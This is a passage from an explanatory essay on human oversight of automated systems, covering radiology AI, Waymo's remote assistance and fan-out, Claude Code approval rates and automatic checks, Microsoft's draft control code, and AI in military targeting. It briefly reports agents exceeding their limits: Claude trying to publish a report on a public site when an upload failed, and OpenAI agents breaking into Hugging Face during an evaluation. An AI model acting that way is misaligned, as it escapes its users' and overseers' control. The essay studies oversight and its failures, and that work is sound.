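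MASAI shows that AI can direct radiologists' attention to where it is most useful. It does not show how often they corrected the software, because no group of women had AI screening without a radiologist. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer because it also assessed AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers and AI alone found 2% fewer. The margins of error overlap, so the radiologist may have added little to cancer detection. She could still have prevented false alarms, which these figures leave out.

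### What makes checking effective

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as the driver of a Level 3 car does. In *error detection*, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that the two together do better than either alone. The checker in the example detects errors but does not achieve synergy.

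They treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection. The overseer collects evidence that something is wrong until she has enough to intervene. If she intervenes on weaker evidence, she will catch more errors (raising *d*) but also overturn more right recommendations (raising *f*). An instruction to be more sceptical therefore tends to raise both. To raise *d* without raising *f*, she needs better evidence or more skill in interpreting it.

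Explanations from the software are a popular way to provide such evidence, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with AI advice, with and without explanations of how fair it was. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations and 56.6% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. This measure counts agreement with both right and wrong advice, so even a large drop would not have proved that people were checking better.

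Information about a system's track record may be more useful. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets responded more strongly than the public to signs that confidence was justified, such as error rates and the extent of testing. Citing earlier research, the study adds that the most effective designs make people verify the output themselves. For example, a radiologist could record her own reading before the software displays its suggestion, although this uses some of the time the software was supposed to save.

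A person who sees one case at a time cannot detect every kind of fault. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers:

- **Real-time:** a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient.
- **Systemic:** a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients, and developers may retrain the system or a hospital committee may restrict it to certain groups.
- **Compliance:** an officer enforces legal and contractual obligations.

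A test of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in England's National Health Service illustrates the need for the systemic layer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the data at these sites differed from the earlier data and that the system's alarm threshold needed recalibration. A radiologist might have noticed a few strange results, but finding the cause required comparing thousands of cases.

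The deploying organisation determines much of what a checker can do. It decides how long she has for each case and whether her targets reward quick acceptance. It has to give her the authority to override the system and train her to recognise its typical mistakes. It also has to make clear who is responsible for what. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for overseeing it, so each might have left the problem to the other.

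Feedback is harder to provide. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer a year or two later, but only if someone tells her. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether he would have come back to court. Green and Chen had to limit their data to released defendants for the same reason. If the judge mistakenly overrides a recommendation to release someone, she won't find out, so she may keep overriding too often.

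### Losing the skill to check

Checking requires a person to know how to do the task, but using the machine may weaken that knowledge, as Bainbridge warned about industrial automation. Gaube and colleagues cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of these before the centres introduced the software and in about 22% afterwards.

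The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the decline. If the software did cause it, the doctors would be not only less able to work when the system is unavailable but also less able to notice when it misses something. A hospital could have them do some examinations without AI to stay in practice, but if the AI finds more adenomas, those patients would be more likely to have one missed.

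### Can a duty to check do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveys 41 policies and argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He finds that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them, so the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that flags families for investigation, and critics object that it is unreliable. The agency replies that a caseworker will make every final decision. This satisfies the rule requiring human oversight and reassures the public, so the agency buys software it might otherwise have rejected. If the caseworker seldom catches the software's mistakes, families are worse off than if there had been no rule and the critics had stopped the purchase. When a mistake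 comes to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved it.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Policymakers have continued to favour the simpler safeguard of human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes it as "quickly becoming the default answer" in US government policy on AI.

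The child-welfare study is the best evidence against Green's first point, because it shows that trained staff with their own information can notice faulty scores. It does not refute his proposal, which would let an agency with such evidence present it and use the software. Gaube and colleagues share Green's worry about an illusion of control and try to specify the conditions under which oversight works, but they do not say what should happen where nobody can meet those conditions. Whether Green is right therefore depends partly on what an agency would do without his rule. If it would use the software anyway, a caseworker who catches even a few mistakes is an improvement, as long as she does not add more than she catches.

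Another objection is that review before adoption cannot catch faults that arise later. The hotline's scores were wrong because of a technical error, and the NHS sites discovered that the system needed recalibrating only when they ran it on their own patients. Someone must watch for such faults while the system is in use. Green's evidence is a reason not to leave this to the person who approves each case.

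## Can one person supervise many systems at once?

A safety driver watches one car, and a radiologist reads one examination at a time. But companies that run robotaxis or AI agents want each person to supervise many systems, since much of the saving from automation disappears if every machine needs its own supervisor. How many systems one person can manage depends on how often they need attention, how long each problem takes, and whether several problems occur at once.

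### The fan-out formula

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can effectively control the *fan-out*. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* gives a formula that earlier researchers proposed for ground robots:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the performance back up. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy.

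Suppose a robotaxi can drive for 120 minutes before it needs one minute of help. After helping it, the supervisor has 120 minutes before it needs her again, which is enough to help 120 other cars. The fan-out is therefore 120/1 + 1 = 121, and she is busy every minute of her shift.

This works only if the cars need help one after another. If all 121 stop at once, the average wait is one hour and the last car waits two. Queues also form by chance. If the time between a car's requests and the time needed to help it both vary randomly around their averages, a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) gives an average wait of about eight minutes for 121 cars, but only half a minute for 40. A company that wants short waits therefore has to leave its supervisors idle much of the time.

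The order in which the supervisor attends to the robots also matters, according to *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, the largest team one person could manage was never smaller than the fan-out. But waiting does less harm in a survey, where it only causes delay, than on a road, which a waiting taxi may block. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, report a new model that is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time, so the fan-out formula is best treated as a rough guide.

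### What Waymo's remote staff can do

Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In early 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 40, and about half the assistants worked in the Philippines, according to a company letter to US senator Ed Markey reported by Futurism. When the software can't determine with enough confidence what to do, such as whether to cross a junction where the traffic lights have failed, it sends a question to an assistant and can use or reject the answer.

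Waymo's remote assistants do not steer or drive the cars, with one partial exception. Some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but they had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, does not let its staff drive remotely at all, according to letters published by Senator Markey's office. Tesla told the senator that its remote workers occasionally drive cars at up to 10 mph.

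A remote assistant could hardly prevent an imminent crash. She would first have to be looking at the right car, and even people sitting at the wheel need about two seconds to take over in an emergency. Waymo therefore leaves urgent hazards to the software and slower problems to people. In Baum and Laux's terms, the assistant is close to being in the loop when a stopped car waits for her answer, but she is out of the loop for almost all the driving.

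Nobody outside Waymo can calculate its fan-out (how many vehicles one person can supervise), because the company does not disclose its neglect time (how long a vehicle can run without human attention). When Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help, Waymo declined to give a figure, calling it "not material". Senator Markey's office (2026) concluded that safety practices vary widely across the industry, and argued that a car with no driver on board needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup at the wheel.

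### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights along major roads in San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a human assistant to confirm that the car may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day. But so many cars sent requests at the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

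At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, according to an account of a later hearing by the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for first responders, so the people trying to clear the roads had to wait.

The power cut made requests coincide and also shortened the neglect time, because a car that had just received help might soon reach another dark signal. If each car needed a minute of help every five minutes instead of every two hours, the fan-out would fall from 121 to 6, far below the roughly 40 cars Waymo had for each assistant. A staffing level based on ordinary days therefore gives little assurance about a day when the same problem affects a whole city.

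Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, said this is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

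Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. Fan-out does not limit an order like this, because one decision can cover ten cars or a thousand. However, someone has to notice that hundreds of separate requests have a common cause. Waymo later began updating the cars' software to account for regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reported. This change should reduce the number of requests.

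More assistants would not help cars that have lost their connection. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be a danger in an earthquake, flood or fire. Stopping may be safe for one car on a quiet street, but not for hundreds of cars in lanes that ambulances need. Each car must therefore be able to get out of the way without human help. Cummings, the engineer who favours certifying machines that outperform people, told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the incident showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

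### Fewer crashes, and a ban from California's freeways

Waymo's safety record is nevertheless good. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*).

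These figures are strong evidence that a car can be safer than a human driver even if nobody can steer it. They do not show that it would be as safe with no people involved, because Waymo's record includes whatever its remote assistants contributed. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about today's cars. And crash statistics leave out harms such as a delayed ambulance.

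On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a construction closure on US Route 101. Separately, a Waymo had tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five areas.

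This was the second pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and gradually returned to freeways from late July. But the DMV said its cars had kept entering construction zones. The cars still carry passengers on city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week.

Remote assistance offers little protection against this kind of mistake. A car contacts an assistant only when its software registers uncertainty, and mistaking a closed lane for an open one does not by itself trigger a request. Human control over the freeway driving came instead from the regulator, which changed the permit, and from managers, who withdrew the whole fleet. Waymo has continued testing on freeways, where its software had proved unreliable, but has brought back specialists who sit behind the wheel and can steer.

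The low crash rate is compatible with the ban because it averages over millions of miles, most of which contain no construction closure. Cars that run the same software are also likely to repeat the same mistake, whereas one human driver misreading a closure is little evidence that the next driver will.

### How people supervise AI agents

A single AI agent can pose the same problem for its supervisor as a fleet of cars, because it may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, originally asked its user to approve each command and file change. Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

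Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with the alerts on infusion pumps, this rate does not show how many they read, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to examine plans more closely than single commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives better evidence of how closely people read permission requests. While 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, a program that examines each action before it takes effect, blocked 937 of the same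 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed. Using both would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the check stops harmless ones.

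Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about 5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had approved every shell command in advance. Another 43% had given blanket approval to programming languages such as Python, which has almost the same effect because an agent can do nearly anything through a Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

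People can also let an agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring. The Decoder, however, reported that they don't intervene much more often than beginners.

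Users' reasons for interrupting support only part of Anthropic's interpretation. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were clearly paying attention, but mostly to the quality and speed of the work. None of the five most common reasons was to stop a dangerous action, though the remaining third of interruptions may include such cases.

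On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than its user interrupts it. This reduces how much the user has to watch, but like Waymo's requests for help, it works only if the software detects when it is uncertain. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Fan-out is harder to estimate for agents than for taxis. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Longer work usually takes longer to check. A user who needed three minutes to check 45 minutes' work could supervise 16 agents, but only two if the check took 45 minutes. An agent's neglect time may also be shorter than its running time, since it may go wrong after five minutes and carry on for another forty.

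### What developers promise about stopping an agent

An interruption is useful only if the agent stops. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft published a draft code for its in-house AI in September 2026. The code bans certain actions, and Microsoft invited feedback on it, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) says the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

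Microsoft's rule about failing a task addresses something agents have already tried. When an upload to an internal drive at Anthropic failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check blocked this and asked the user what to do. Under the rule, the model itself should have given up or asked the user.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. Training a model to accept shutdown is also a weaker safeguard than a stop that works whatever the model does, like the emergency stop on a factory machine. A company can stop an agent this way by ending its program from outside or cutting off its access to files and accounts. Even these barriers can fail, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

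A supervisor also has to know when to use a working stop control. An agent can delete a database faster than a person can read the command, so the right to stop it mid-task helps mainly with long tasks whose early steps can be undone.

### Every action or only the exceptions

Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It says such laws would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that the test should be whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules. Still, requiring people to approve each command looks like a weak safeguard if they refuse only one dangerous command in seven, or one in twenty after a long session.

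A user who approves each action separately can also miss harm that develops over several steps. An agent might read a customer list, copy part of it into a report and then upload the report to a public website. Each request may look harmless on its own, especially if the user has forgotten what was in the report.

Under supervision by exception, a person deals only with the cases that the system or an automatic check refers to her. She has fewer decisions to make and can give each one more thought. But she never sees a mistake that the software does not detect, such as a car's turn into a construction zone or the 116 commands that Anthropic's check allowed.

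Evidence from real use somewhat favours the automatic check. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the check. However, an AI model graded the harm, and people may have used the two modes for different kinds of work, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

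Designers can make supervision by exception stricter by having the software refer more cases, but this reduces fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise. If each robotaxi referred a case every 60 minutes instead of every 120, one person could handle 61 cars instead of 121. Referring more cases would also produce a longer queue of requests in an emergency.

Another option is to require approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API. For every 1,000 actions, a supervisor would have about eight requests to review. She might read eight carefully, but someone still has to identify the irreversible actions correctly beforehand. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

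To find mistakes that no system has flagged, people have to look at cases that seem to have gone well. If one action in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, a reviewer who inspects 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing a mistake. She would have to inspect about 3,000 for a 95% chance, and she would still have to recognise the mistake. She can do better by choosing cases where a known weakness is likely to matter, such as every robotaxi trip that passed a construction site.

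## What does human control require when software selects military targets?

Unlike many mistakes in an AI agent's code, an air strike cannot be undone, so someone has to notice a wrong target before the weapon hits it. Several people usually have the chance, because they work on the target in turn between the first image and the strike.

### From sensor data to a strike

Suppose a drone films lorries entering a warehouse. Software marks the lorries in the footage, and an analyst concludes from the footage and intercepted phone calls that the building holds missiles. Under US procedures, other analysts then *vet* the target by checking the intelligence behind it. Staff *validate* it by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. They also check a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. If the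 warehouse passes, it goes on a target list. A commander decides whether to strike it, planners choose a weapon and a time, and an aircrew carries out the attack.

People can therefore exercise control at four points:

| Decision | What a person decides | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | What forces may attack, where, and at what risk to civilians | The criteria are too broad |
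| Approving a list | Whether the intelligence shows that each place is a lawful target | The intelligence is false or out of date |
| Approving a strike | Whether to attack this target now, with this weapon | Civilians have arrived since the last check |
| Calling it off | Whether something has changed since the approval | Nobody is watching, or nobody can recall the weapon |

A later decision can sometimes correct an earlier one. An aircrew that sees children outside the warehouse can turn back even if the analysts missed them, but a crew that sees only a roof has to rely on the target list. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual that warns of "negative strategic repercussions" if staff prepare targets carelessly.

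The criteria for selecting targets affect every target chosen under them. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that planned US strikes go through several layers of vetting, during which military lawyers review the intelligence. It also reports that the Trump administration widened the range of people whom forces may target. A lawyer who reviews strikes as carefully as before may therefore approve one that she would have rejected under the earlier rules.

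### Weapons that attack and software that recommends

Software can recommend targets to people, who decide whether to attack them, or it can run a weapon that selects and attacks targets itself. If a commander ignores a recommendation, there is no strike, but an autonomous weapon attacks unless someone stops it.

In a scenario that the legal scholar Lena Trabucco describes for the Modern War Institute, a drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and asks its operator to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The request for approval makes the operator seem to be in the loop, but she is only on it, because the drone fires unless she refuses. If it had been designed to fire only with her approval, it would have held its fire and the enemy might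 have escaped.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, shot it down. Ten days later, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had taken for a ballistic missile. The two incidents killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited defence against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. It called for more oversight by operators.

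### Directive 3000.09

US policy on such weapons is set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The latest public version, which the Department of Defense issued in 2023 to replace the 2012 directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. For example, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks for it to attack, even if the weapon controls when it fires. It is autonomous if the operator orders it to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, because a type of tank is not a specific group.

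Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on tactics as well as technology. The directive classifies missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in view when the missile starts searching. The same missile might select something else if fired towards a busier road. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap in US policy.

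For both kinds of weapon, the directive keeps the 2012 requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 revision again did not explain the phrase, as the Arms Control Association pointed out. The vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A commander can exercise judgment without approving each attack, by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets.

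The directive is more specific about design. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Its interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An "operator-supervised" weapon must let people stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. Weapon B would probably not qualify, because it allows very little time for a veto.

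Developers also have to test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it, and test it again when its software changes. Before fielding it, they must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which under the directive does not mean minimising the risk by never attacking.

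Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people who are not targets. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised defences that protect bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment. Air defences like the Patriot appear to qualify, although an aircraft misidentified as a missile may have people in it.

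The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 waiver covered testing and the ability to intervene. The newer one is formally narrower, because other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested, reviewed for legality and designed for human judgment. But when the senior review is waived, its officials no longer check that the developers have met those requirements.

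The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Michael Horowitz told reporters, according to Breaking Defense. Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 paper with the light-bulb example, was the Pentagon official responsible for the policy when the revision appeared. Outsiders also have a hard time judging how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through them. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, recorded in AGORA, has since required the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

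### The rewrite of 2026

The Trump administration began to loosen this framework in January 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Human Rights Watch argues in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January memo on AI "apparently" removed the requirement of human judgment. But the memo did not rewrite the directive, and Liang still described the requirement as established policy that summer.

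In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in designating targets, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline was 3 September, but the directive's January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

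Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He feared that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgment. His worry is reasonable, since all three victims of the Patriot incidents were shot down by friendly forces.

Some members of Congress want to write the requirements into law. Liang describes a draft from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would keep the phrase about human judgment but spell out more of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The directive's principles require AI capabilities to have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". A bill in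 the U.S. Senate (2026), on which the committee largely based its draft, would instead require human operators to retain that ability, along with a means of deactivating the system. The committee's draft is otherwise favorable to autonomous weapons, and its passage was uncertain.

The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside its rules, even if commanders follow every recommendation. CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

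The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it in December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces used software in the other way, to recommend targets to people. Their system, Maven, from the company Palantir, combines intelligence for targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the United States had never carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.

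Maven draws on several separate models, and RUSI, a British defence institute, stresses that it does not turn raw data into finished, approved targets. Some of the models analyse images, which has been Maven's purpose since at least 2017, and others are chatbots. An anonymous official quoted in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* said staff give a chatbot a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, taking into account factors such as where aircraft are. People then review the ranking and are responsible for acting on it.

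One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

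Palantir and the officials could both be right. If an old record listed the school as a military building, the software might have passed it on as designed, and the fault would lie with whoever should have updated the record or compared it with a recent image. If warnings were ignored, someone had noticed a problem but lacked either the authority to act or the attention of those who could. If reliance on AI was the cause, staff may have accepted a recommendation that other evidence contradicted, which is automation bias. The Pentagon's findings could show which of these happened, but until it publishes them, the public cannot tell whether Maven recommended the school or whether anyone checked it before the strike.

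Anthropic had tried to limit military use of its models, but only in domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A rule against such weapons would not have prevented a strike that a person approved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that Trump's June memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed, which removes one way for developers to intervene.

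### Fourteen minutes per target

A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams shared the targets equally, they would have about 14 minutes per target. To spend an hour on every target, the military would need about 42 teams working at any moment, or 125 teams each working one eight-hour shift.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing raised the same concern about speed. The usual reply is that people remain involved. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out that analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders make the final decision. But listing these people does not show how much time they had or what they could check. The law does not settle this either. It makes commanders responsible for lethal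 decisions but sets no explicit limit on where they may use AI in reaching them, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

The arithmetic is valid only if people reviewed the targets on the day of the strikes. Armed forces prepare target lists in peacetime, and analysts may have spent weeks on some of the targets in Iran. The number of strikes therefore does not prove that anyone approved a target in 14 minutes.

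If analysts vet a building early, its use can change before the strike, so someone has to check it again shortly beforehand. If each check takes five minutes with a recent image to hand, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which four analysts at a time, working in shifts, could complete in a day. A tempo of 1,000 strikes a day makes it hard to investigate every target from the beginning but leaves enough time for a second look at each one, so speed alone would be a poor excuse for the Minab strike if outdated intelligence caused it.

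A second look helps only if the analyst can still change the outcome. RUSI warns that when people and machines work at different paces, the technology may drive human decisions. If aircraft are already on their way and the next target is due in 86 seconds, an analyst with doubts has to delay an operation that everyone else expects to continue. To give her a real ability to intervene, the commander could require that a target be removed from the list unless someone has confirmed it that day, so that withholding confirmation would prevent the strike.

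### Can autonomy make force more discriminate?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could spare civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A soldier who sees a figure holding something may shoot first, because waiting could get her killed. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers can have it hold fire until the target's identification is more certain. It does not feel fear or anger, and it can combine more sensor data than a person can. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States added that autonomy can make munitions that miss their targets less dangerous, for instance by having them destroy or deactivate themselves.

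Trabucco similarly argues that human thinking can be slower than a machine's and prone to mistakes, so requiring approval for each attack gives up much of the benefit of autonomy. She would rather have people exercise more of their control earlier, when they design the weapon and choose where to use it. For example, a mistake at sea or in a desert would put far fewer civilians at risk. She also doubts that approval is as meaningful as it looks, because an operator who reads that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may respond differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance it is not, although both have the same information.

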